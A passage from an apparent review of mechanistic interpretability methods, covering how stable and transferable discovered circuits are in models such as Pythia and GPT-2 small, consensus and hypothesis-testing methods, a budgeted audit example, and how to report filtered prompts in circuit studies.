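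Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model has other routes. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Redundancy does not fully explain this drop, because removing one edge already breaks the chain. Wang and colleagues had also classed head 10.7 as pushing the model away from the right name. The three edges may therefore solve the task in isolation in a way the full model does not.

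Pruning methods can also choose arbitrarily between sufficient routes. ACDC, a widely used method, works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and permanently deleting the edge if the output barely changes. If routes A and B are each sufficient and ACDC tests A first, it deletes A because B still works, and then has to keep B; if it tests B first, it keeps A. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

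High overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, the circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.62 to 1.00 when compared by component, and those for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. When compared by neuron, no two tasks had an index above 0.12. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that predicts steps in proofs, where edge overlap sometimes fell to the level of random circuits while the set of selected heads stayed stable. Reports of overlap therefore need to state the level at which the circuits were compared.

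Circuit overlap also needs a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the overlap between circuits for different grading tasks with the overlap between circuits from two halves of one task's data. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits from the two halves overlapped at least as much as those for different tasks did.

### Circuits for rare and common tokens

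Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges compute different things. They used the same task throughout, which was to copy a repeated sequence of unrelated tokens, and changed only how common the tokens were. The contrast prompt replaces the repeated part with random tokens, so there is nothing to copy.

They used four frequency bands, with centres ranging from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens of training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. Three draws of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC because EAP-IG circuits of the same size performed poorly on this task. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

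| Pythia model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Accuracy kept by strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 14% |

#### Structural overlap

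In every model, circuits from different token-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. So token frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But the difference in the overlap index is at most 0.032, while redrawing prompts within one band of the 1.4B model is enough to lower the index to 0.385.

Circuits for rare tokens, which were larger in all but the smallest model, also transferred better. In the 1.4B model, they scored 92.1% on common tokens, while circuits for common tokens scored 71.7% on rare ones. The larger circuits contain most of the smaller ones' edges, which probably explains this asymmetry better than specialisation does. On a second task, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

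#### Transfer of band-specific edges

The *strict core* consists of the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues added a band's own edges to this core and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on own band

If the added edges served only their own band, this ratio would be near zero. It was 97% (0.733/0.756) for the 1.4B model, and the lowest value was 81%, for the 70M model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

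It is less clear which edges produced these gains. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports that they close almost none of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Yet the gains in the table equal that whole gap in every model, possibly because the added edges included some that several bands share. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well, but gives less information about the edges unique to each band.

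A small advantage on the circuit's own band remained, between 0.016 and 0.029, and was statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the way they disabled the other edges, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the added edges raised accuracy by less than 0.005 in the three largest models, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear. With average activations, the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be significant. Their statement that they found "no reliable evidence" of different computations fits these results better than a claim that none exist.

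#### The shared core

The strict core becomes less useful as models grow, and in the 1.4B model it keeps only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In all models above 70M, a *majority core* of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of the accuracy the strict core loses. If a model has interchangeable routes, ACDC will sometimes leave out an edge it usually selects, and a single omission removes that edge from the strict core.

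The strict core also contains the parts of a known copying mechanism. Some heads record which token came just before each position. Later heads use this record to find where the current token appeared earlier and copy the token that followed it. In the 1B model, the core contains every head that the researchers classed as this second type.

#### Interchange of internal states

An *interchange intervention* uses activation patching between two ordinary prompts to test whether the output for one changes to the answer for the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the running total at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points when both prompts came from the same band.

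These figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in two of those models and near the end in the other two. By then, the running total may already contain the answer, so swapping it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model computed it. The result shows that the bands represent the answer in the same form. Swapping the output of an earlier step, such as the record of preceding tokens, would be better evidence that they also compute it the same way.

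#### What the tests could have missed

Finding no difference between two circuits is weak evidence that they are one mechanism unless the tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue token, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to recall a memorised pairing. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, disabling the later attention heads damaged only copying, while disabling the later MLPs damaged only recall.

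The researchers ran the same analysis on those six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211 and a transfer efficiency of −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use almost separate parts of a model. Mechanisms in pretrained models may overlap much more, and the control does not show that the tests could distinguish those.

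For the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and could easily miss a smaller one. It also treated each edge as the same at every token position, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would still appear interchangeable.

The second task was subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". Transfer efficiency was 94–99% across the three bands that could be matched for word length. Only the 410M model had a significant own-band advantage (0.019). The majority core again matched the full circuits' accuracy, but the researchers did not repeat the interchange test.

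### Keeping only the selected edges

A transfer test can give a misleading result if it runs more of the model than the circuit contains. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those 50 edges. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps that edge and disables the other 49. *Source-level evaluation* keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model, from about 12% to about 97%. A full circuit already scores 88% in the 1.4B model, so its accuracy cannot rise that much. But because source-level evaluation restores every outgoing edge, almost any circuit might work on every set of prompts, and a transfer test would then miss real differences. Source-level results can still be used to test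 whether a set of components is sufficient, but they cannot support a claim about particular edges.

### Circuits that fail on different prompts

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached a very different conclusion about GPT-2 small. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way. The study covered only indirect object identification and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, ablation, contrast prompt, performance metric, threshold, prompt variant and seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

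The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves, and the statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. When both circuits in a pair were the same size, the stated layers still differed for 27.1% of pairs.

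Mahale also compared these statements with statements from random circuits of matching sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones were more consistent: the full statement differed for 27.5% of real pairs and 42.3% of random pairs. With all sizes pooled, the real circuits seemed less consistent than the random ones, whose statements differed for 67.7% of pairs, but random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 heads and MLPs, so they always give the same statement.

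#### What a kappa of 0.0146 means

To find out whether the circuits were different versions of one mechanism, Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate circuits often agree by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts by chance, so kappa is zero. If they fail on exactly the same prompts, kappa is 1. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but their kappa was 0.0146, which means about 59.7% agreement was expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as an answer to the frequency-band study.

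The two studies differ in ways that could account for much of the disagreement.

| | Frequency-band study | Mahale's study |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Token frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Models and tasks | Five Pythia models, copying and agreement | GPT-2 small, indirect object identification |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70M | From 51% to 95%, depending on size |
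| Main functional test | Accuracy on other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts |

Many of Mahale's circuits barely perform the task. A third of them have only ten edges, and accuracy at the low end is 51%, about what guessing between two names would give. Two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near zero, whatever mechanism the full model uses. These weak circuits were retained partly because of the eligibility rule. More than half of the retained circuits qualified on comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit rather than how well the circuit performs alone. The comprehensiveness metric rejected 0.3% of its candidates, while the sufficiency metric rejected 78%.

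Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so weak circuits don't fully explain the low agreement. But the full model makes hardly any errors on this task, so most of the circuits' failures come from leaving out the rest of the model. Two circuits could carry the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts because each lacks different supporting edges. The seed and prompt variant also changed which prompts Mahale used, and if the kappa calculation compared circuits tested on different prompts, their results could agree only by chance.

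Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured agreement on individual prompts, without correcting for chance, and found 78–93% agreement in the four larger models. Their circuits were right on about 88–96% of prompts, so the circuits would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Kappa might therefore be low in their study as well. Both sets of results are compatible with circuits that do equally well on average but fail on different prompts. Mahale's study shows that an analyst's choices can change the reported explanation, but a low kappa is not good evidence that the model has many mechanisms.

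### A shared core across prompts

Work with learned features gives some support to the idea of a common core. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph of the features that made the concept detectable. They covered toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

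The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues interpret this as many circuits with one core, but they only counted how often features appeared and did not test whether the recurring ones were sufficient by themselves. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative prompts. It seems to respond to the type of text, so a feature can recur in most cases without distinguishing the two answers.

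Another of their experiments gives good evidence of separate mechanisms. For each prompt, they drew one graph for the probe's score and another for the model's next token. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the token graph changed the next token every time but lowered the score by just 0.7. Low overlap between the graphs could not have shown that each function can be disrupted with little or no effect on the other.

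### Building a transfer matrix

Researchers can apply these tests to any two prompt families:

1. Choose the ablation, the circuit size and the smallest loss of faithfulness that would matter. Do this before looking at the results.
2. Find several circuits for each family from redrawn prompts, all of the same size.
3. Test every circuit on new prompts from both families, with edge-level evaluation.
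4. Put the average scores in a matrix, with a row for the family that supplied the circuit and a column for the family used to test it.
5. Within each column, subtract the other family's score from the home family's score. This is the *transfer loss*.

Comparing within columns matters because one family may be harder than the other. A circuit from a hard family can score better on an easy family than on its own, and comparing along the row would then hide a real loss.

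Here is one such matrix, with invented faithfulness scores:

| | Tested on family 1 | Tested on family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from family 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Circuit from family 2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The transfer loss is 0.91 − 0.89 = 0.02 on family 1 and 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 on family 2. Suppose the redraws give each loss a 95% interval of ±0.06, and the researchers decided beforehand that a loss of 0.10 would matter. Both intervals have an upper end of 0.08, which is below 0.10, so the circuits are interchangeable by that standard. The next table lists this matrix and four others, one per row. "1 on 2" means the circuit from family 1 tested on family 2.

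| 1 on 1 | 1 on 2 | 2 on 1 | 2 on 2 | Loss on family 1 | Loss on family 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Interchangeable |
| 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | Different mechanisms likely |
| 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.03 | Family 1 needs something extra |
| 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 | Inconclusive: too much noise |
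| 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Inconclusive: poor circuits |

In the third matrix, the circuit from family 1 works on both families, but the circuit from family 2 works only on family 2. The first circuit may contain the second plus a step that only family 1 requires. Unequal circuit sizes could also produce this pattern, so step 2 holds the size fixed.

The fourth matrix is inconclusive because its intervals, 0.02 to 0.14 and 0.03 to 0.15, include values on both sides of 0.10. Both exclude zero, so there is probably some loss. More redraws would narrow the intervals. The fifth matrix has tiny losses, but neither circuit explains even its own family. More redraws would not fix that, and the researchers need larger circuits or a better method.

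#### From interchangeable circuits to one mechanism

Even the first matrix does not prove there is one mechanism. A model could have two separate routes that each work on both families, and each circuit might contain a different one. Three further tests help rule this out.

In the *core-only test*, researchers keep the edges that appear in most of the circuits from both families and run them alone on new prompts. If this core scores 0.88, the circuits share a sufficient mechanism and differ mainly in edges they can do without. If it scores 0.05, they may use different routes to do the same job. Researchers should compare the core with random sets of the same number of edges from the same circuits. They should also report the strict core, since the two cores can differ substantially, as they did in Pythia-1.4B.

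The interchange test swaps an intermediate state between prompts from different families, at a step before the answer is available. In indirect object identification, that state could be the signal that marks which name is repeated. If the output changes as it would after a swap within one family, the model uses that signal the same way in both families. If swaps work within families but fail between them, the model represents that step differently in each family, even if the final answers look alike.

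The last test is a control with a known answer. It should find that circuits from two draws of prompts from the same family are interchangeable, and that circuits from a model built to use two mechanisms are not. The difference between those two mechanisms should be about as subtle as the one under investigation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to grade that subtlety. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Their measure of whether two models use the same algorithm averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A test that can separate sorting from counting could therefore miss the difference between two ways of sorting.

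## Choosing robustness checks to match the claim

Few groups have the resources to resample prompts, hold out templates, test transfer and retrain models for every circuit they find. How many of these checks a study needs depends on what it claims.

The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest. Each needs the evidence in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Claim | Least evidence | Result that would defeat it |
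|---|---|---|
| These parts matter on these prompts | Exact patching of the parts, compared with random parts | Patching them changes the output no more than patching random parts |
| This circuit serves this prompt family | Faithfulness on new prompts and on prompts the filter dropped, compared with random circuits of the same size | Low faithfulness on new prompts, or no advantage over random circuits |
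| This mechanism serves the task in this model | Tests on held-out families, transfer in both directions, and a swap of an intermediate state | Circuits that work on their own family but fail on the others |
| Models of this kind learn it | A separate analysis of each of several retrained models, counting failed runs | Retrained models that do the task without the mechanism, in more runs than the claim allows |

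The last column omits unstable edges because a circuit can change from sample to sample and still work each time. Instability refutes only a claim that names the exact edges. For the last claim, the number of models matters, since finding a mechanism in five out of five models is compatible with just under half of models having it.

Researchers can also move up the table to a stronger claim without noticing. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a project website on standards of evidence, describes how this usually happens. Patching identifies some heads, the researchers name them "name movers", and soon they write that the model computes indirect object identification through them. Each step claims more, but the only evidence is still the original patching result. The site recommends writing "a circuit" that is faithful under a named procedure, and saying "the circuit" only after at least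 two procedures with different assumptions agree.

### The suggested bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues propose a tentative threshold for calling a circuit stable, which is a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. If a circuit falls short, they recommend that researchers warn readers its structure may be unreliable. The circuits in their own study had a mean index of 0.561.

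How strict this threshold is depends on the size of the circuit. Two circuits with *n* edges each must share about 0.89*n* of them to reach an index of 0.8. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges, since sharing 17 gives 17/23 = 0.74 and sharing 18 gives 18/22 = 0.82.

| Edges in each circuit | Shared edges needed | Edges that may differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 |
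| 100 | 89 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 889 | 111 |

Two circuits of equal size with nine edges or fewer have to match exactly. This matters because the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when they varied the settings had between three and 33 edges. Two circuits can also fail the check only because they differ in size. A 20-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 25-edge one has an index of exactly 0.80, which is not enough.

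The bar applies to the mean over all pairs, which can be high even when some resamples give a completely different circuit. Suppose 90 of 100 resamples give one circuit and the other ten give another that shares no edge with it. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,050 have an index of 1 and 900 have an index of 0, so the mean is 0.82 and the circuit passes.

### Overlap by chance

Large circuits overlap even if researchers pick their edges at random. Two random selections of *n* edges from *N* share about *n*²/*N*, which gives an index of roughly

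*n* / (2*N* − *n*)

Two random sets of 100 edges from 1,000 share about ten edges, a Jaccard index of 0.05, while two random sets of 500 share about 250, an index of 0.33. An observed index of 0.40 is therefore strong evidence of agreement between the smaller circuits but very weak evidence of agreement between the larger ones. Rescaling the index as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) gives 0.37 for the smaller circuits and 0.10 for the larger ones.

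Two random circuits that each contain 1% of GPT-2 small's edges have an index of only about 0.005. But when *Certified Circuits* tested ordinary EAP-IG on indirect object prompts with distracting clauses, accuracy peaked with circuits containing 80% of the edges. Two random circuits of that size have an index of 0.67. Comparing components instead of edges also raises the baseline, because GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs. Two random sets of 80 have an index of about 0.34.

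The formula assumes that every edge is equally likely to appear, which makes the baseline too low for connected circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) builds more realistic random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit has the required number of edges. Researchers need a baseline like this, matched to the size of their circuits, to interpret the Jaccard index, whatever threshold they choose.

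### Certified Circuits: voting over random deletions

Instead of measuring stability afterwards, researchers can build it into the search. *Certified Circuits* does this by repeatedly deleting examples from the "concept dataset", the images or prompts that represent the behaviour:

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability, 60% in the main image experiments.
2. Run an ordinary discovery method on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
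3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Put a component in the circuit if the votes show, with high statistical confidence, that its probability of selection is above a threshold, here 95%. Rule it out if its probability of exclusion is above 95%. Otherwise, leave it undecided, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

The votes lead to a mathematical guarantee. Suppose someone replaces one example in the dataset. In 60% of the runs, the deletion step removes that example anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. The component's probability of selection can therefore change by at most 40 percentage points. If it was above 95%, it stays above 55%, and most runs still select the component. With deletion probability *p* and threshold *τ*, the same argument covers

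*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

additions, removals or replacements. For *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, *r* is 1.

The paper states that the certified circuit cannot change within this limit, but the proof covers only the majority vote. After one replacement, a component's probability of selection could fall from 96% to 56%. Most runs would still select it, but a researcher who repeated the whole procedure would leave it undecided and drop it.

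Tolerating more changes requires deleting more data. In the language experiments, *r* ranges from 8 to 59, but the procedure deletes 95–99% of the 100 prompts in each dataset, so an average run uses only one to five. At 99%, independent deletions would leave no prompts in about 37% of runs, so the outcome also depends on what the discovery method returns for an empty dataset. Even the largest *r* does not cover replacing all 100 prompts with ones from new templates.

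To test stability, the researchers repeated the procedure with 40 seeds for 100 classes of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.973, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance if the circuits were about as large as the paper's best ImageNet circuits. The seeds changed only the random deletions, so the high overlap shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a repeatable vote. It does not show that new images or a retrained network would give the same circuit.

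Accuracy is harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits classified 94% of images correctly, compared with 7% for the full network, so they did not reproduce the network's behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so one that always predicted that class would score 100%.

### CIRCUS: keeping what survives every setting

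*CIRCUS* applies a similar idea to the settings of the analysis. It prunes a single prompt's attribution graph several times, using different node and edge thresholds. An edge's stability score is the share of pruned graphs that contain it. Edges in all of the graphs form the core, edges in at least half but not all are "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

If each threshold setting is stricter than the one before, each pruned graph lies inside the previous one, and the edges common to all of them are just the strictest graph. This happened on all 50 prompts when *CIRCUS* used three such settings in Gemma-2-2B. The solution is to cross the thresholds, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many of their edges and another keeps many nodes but few of their edges. With nine crossed settings, the shared edges matched a single pruned graph on only eight of the 50 prompts.

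Activation patching supports the claim that the core matters. Patching the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output 57% as far as patching every node that appeared in any pruned graph. Patching the same number of random nodes shifted it 20% as far.

Parekh's blog post *The Parliament in the Model* describes the method as varying the example prompts and the attribution method as well as the pruning thresholds. The paper's experiments vary only the thresholds, so they support the claim that the result for one prompt does not depend on where the researcher set the cut-off. They do not test whether the core would survive a change of prompt.

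### Mechanisms that only some prompts use

Consensus methods may discard a real mechanism that only a minority of prompts use, depending on what each vote measures. Suppose an edge scores 0.6 on 20% of prompts and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.12. A researcher finds many circuits, each from a random sample of prompts, and requires 90% agreement to include or exclude an edge.

| Prompts behind each vote | Score threshold | Votes for the edge | Decision |
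|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 20% | Undecided |
| 5 | 0.10 | 67% | Undecided |
| 500 | 0.10 | 97% | In |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.3% | Out |

With 500 prompts per vote, consensus keeps the edge if the edge's average is safely above the threshold. If the average is below it, the edge would be lost even without voting, but the near-unanimous vote makes the exclusion look more certain than it should. With one or five prompts per vote, the voting itself removes an edge that an analysis of the full dataset would probably have kept. The objection therefore applies to the language experiments in *Certified Circuits*, which use one to five prompts per run.

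Such a procedure might discard the edges responsible for a model's errors. Errors occur on a minority of prompts, so these edges are likely to receive few votes. In those experiments, the full model was right on 79% of harder indirect object prompts with distracting clauses, the ordinary circuit on 85% and the certified circuit on 91%. The smaller circuits may have outperformed the model because they lost such edges.

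*CIRCUS* provides weaker evidence for the objection than it appears to. In one analysis, it reports that contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence and the core carried 78%. The two groups don't overlap, yet the percentages add up to 123%, so they must measure influence in different ways. The best single setting for each prompt also retained more influence than the core on 44 of 50 prompts, but this was almost inevitable unless the comparison trimmed the graphs to equal size, because every pruned graph contains the whole core.

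Analysing each prompt family before pooling also avoids most of this problem, because the edge in the example gets every vote among the 20% of prompts that use it. Researchers can also publish the undecided edges with their vote shares. Parekh suggests that unstable edges may mark redundant or context-dependent routes, which a full account of the model would have to explain.

### Hypothesis tests for a fixed circuit

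A consensus procedure decides which edges belong in a circuit. Shi and colleagues instead take a finished circuit and test whether it has the properties that researchers usually expect:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows a deviation of ten percentage points.
- *Independence*: once researchers disable the circuit, the performance of the remaining model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
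- *Minimality*: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of them from models compiled from written programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying a repeated sequence, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
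| Completing Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about half of those from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal. In a more lenient test, however, both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

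Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence, because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a problem, and a test with few prompts often misses real ones. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 70% of prompts, well outside the permitted range of 40–60%. It would still pass about 89% of the time with 20 prompts, but almost never with 500. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit could pass even if it were far too confident on half of the prompts and far too hesitant on the other half.

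All of these tests take the circuit as given. They cannot show whether another sample of prompts would have produced the same circuit, whether a different circuit would pass equally well, or what happens on other templates. They are useful evidence for the second claim in the ladder, that a circuit serves a prompt family, but we could still learn little about the task as a whole from a circuit that passes them all.

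### An audit on a limited budget

A hypothetical team has found a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small using EAP-IG and 500 prompts from five templates. A correctness filter had removed 100 of the original 600 prompts. The team wants to claim that the circuit is how the model identifies indirect objects, the third claim in the ladder. It can use 20,000 model runs, counting a forward pass as one run and a backward pass as two.

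It makes sense to start with quick checks that could refute the claim. A circuit's failure on other templates is informative only if the circuit works on the templates used to find it.

| Check | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the circuit on 200 new prompts from the same templates | 600 | Faithfulness 0.85 |
| 2. Test it on the 100 prompts that the filter removed | 300 | Faithfulness 0.78 |
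| 3. Resample the saved scores 100 times, then test the edges that recur in over 90% of resamples | 200 | Mean Jaccard 0.74; 150 recurring edges with faithfulness 0.81 |
| 4. Test 20 random connected circuits of 200 edges on the prompts from check 1 | 4,000 | Highest faithfulness 0.10 |
| 5. Test the circuit on ten new templates, with 50 prompts each | 1,500 | About 0.80 on six templates and 0.10 on four |
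| 6. Find a 200-edge circuit for those four templates from 300 further prompts, and test it on both groups | 5,500 | 0.83 on the four templates, 0.12 on the original ones |

Check 3 takes little extra work because the team saved each prompt's edge scores. Its Jaccard index is below the 0.8 threshold, but this does not rule out the claim. The 150 recurring edges perform nearly as well as the full circuit, so the team can base its account on them and report the other edges as uncertain.

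Check 5 casts serious doubt on the claim that one mechanism serves the whole task. The circuit fails on four templates, all of which put the giver's name after the gift, as in "the drink went from John to". Check 6 shows that neither EAP-IG nor the circuit size caused the failure, because the same method finds a good circuit of the same size for these sentences. Each circuit works only on its own templates, which refutes the claim regardless of any stability in check 3.

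The team has 7,900 runs left. Retraining the model would waste them, since the claim has already failed in the original model. Exact patching of every edge would take tens of millions of runs. The best use of the remaining runs is to repeat checks 1 and 5 on the 150 recurring edges with a different kind of contrast prompt. If those edges still pass, the team can claim that the edges are enough to reproduce most of the model's preference for the right name on the original five templates and the six similar ones.

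## Reporting which prompts and cases were left out

The team in the audit had kept the 100 prompts its filter removed, so it could test its circuit on them. Readers of a published study can't judge a filter's effect unless the researchers report how many cases it removed, what rule it used and when they chose that rule.

### Two protocols for one experiment

Erramilli (2026) gives an unusually full account of which prompts and cases were left out of *ObserverBench*, a benchmark that tests whether an estimate of a model's internal workings is good enough to guide an intervention. In one experiment, Erramilli looks for attention heads that help the language model Qwen2.5-7B copy a value. The prompt lists pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats "B", which the model should follow with "blue". Erramilli compares the scores of only three candidates: the target "blue" and the distractors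 "red" and "green".

The first protocol required the model to prefer the target on at least 95% of prompts. It did so on 92.97%, and Erramilli stopped the run before opening any attention or intervention results. The second protocol kept the 95% requirement but used new prompts and added an eligibility rule, which Erramilli fixed before the analysis. The rule required the model to rank the target first among the three candidates, prefer it by a margin of at least log 4, and produce finite scores. That margin makes the target at least four times as probable as the average distractor, so the target has at least two thirds of the three candidates' combined probability.

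| Step | Prompts | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 3,072 | 100% |
| Passed the eligibility and coverage checks | 2,612 | 85% |
| Used in the experiment | 1,536 | 50% |

Because Erramilli reports the stopped run, readers know that there were two attempts and that Erramilli did not lower the requirement to 90% after the first one failed. They can also see a weakness in the second attempt, where the model gets every eligible prompt right by definition, so the 95% requirement tests something only if it applies before the filter.

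Readers can use the number of prompts kept and dropped to calculate how much the filter could have distorted the results. If it kept 85% of the prompts, the average score on those prompts differs from the average on all prompts by at most 0.42 standard deviations, measured across all prompts.

Erramilli chose 1,536 of the eligible prompts by hash order. A hash function turns each prompt into a number that looks random but is always the same for that prompt. The order doesn't depend on the model's scores, so a researcher can't use it to favour convenient prompts, and anyone with the prompts can repeat the selection.

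The most important disclosure is that the model's most probable next token was the target on only 24.45% of the unfiltered prompts. The model usually ranked the target (say, "blue") above the two distractors ("red" and "green"), but it ranked some fourth token above all three. If the figure refers to the same 3,072 candidates, the target ranked first on 751 of them. Even if all 751 were eligible, another token would have ranked first on at least 71% of the eligible prompts. Erramilli therefore asks only which heads help Qwen distinguish the right value from the two distractors when it already does so. Without the 24.45% figure, readers could easily have taken the result as an explanation of how the model copies text.

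A second experiment, on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, failed its baseline check. The model ranked the right name higher on 86.7% of prompts, below the required 90%, and on only 57.8% for the worst of eight templates. If each template had the same number of prompts, dropping that one would have raised the overall figure to about 91%. Erramilli removed no prompts, reported the failure and limited the conclusion. Erramilli then ran a new test with other templates, on which the model scored 97.7%.

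### Why a private commit is not preregistration

Before obtaining any results from Qwen, Erramilli saved the code and settings of each protocol in a private commit, a time-stamped snapshot in version control. Erramilli says that this records the order of access to the data but is not an independent preregistration. Outsiders have to trust such a record, because whoever controls a private repository can change its dates, rewrite its history, or keep several plans and reveal only the one that worked.

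*Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* defines preregistration as a time-stamped plan that researchers write before they collect or examine the data. They usually submit it to a public registry, so readers can compare the plan with the finished paper. Researchers can also register a plan under an embargo, which keeps it private temporarily. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of language model experiments, the researchers did this on the Open Science Framework and published a hash of the file. If anyone edited the plan, the file would no longer match the hash.

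### A reporting form

A short form can record this information for any circuit study. The entries below describe an invented study of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", where the correct next word is "are".

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended population | English sentences in the present tense with one other noun between subject and verb |
| Source of prompts | A program that fills eight templates, with 300 prompts each |
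| Families tried and dropped | Two further templates, dropped on 3 March before any model run, because both verb forms are acceptable ("The group of students") |
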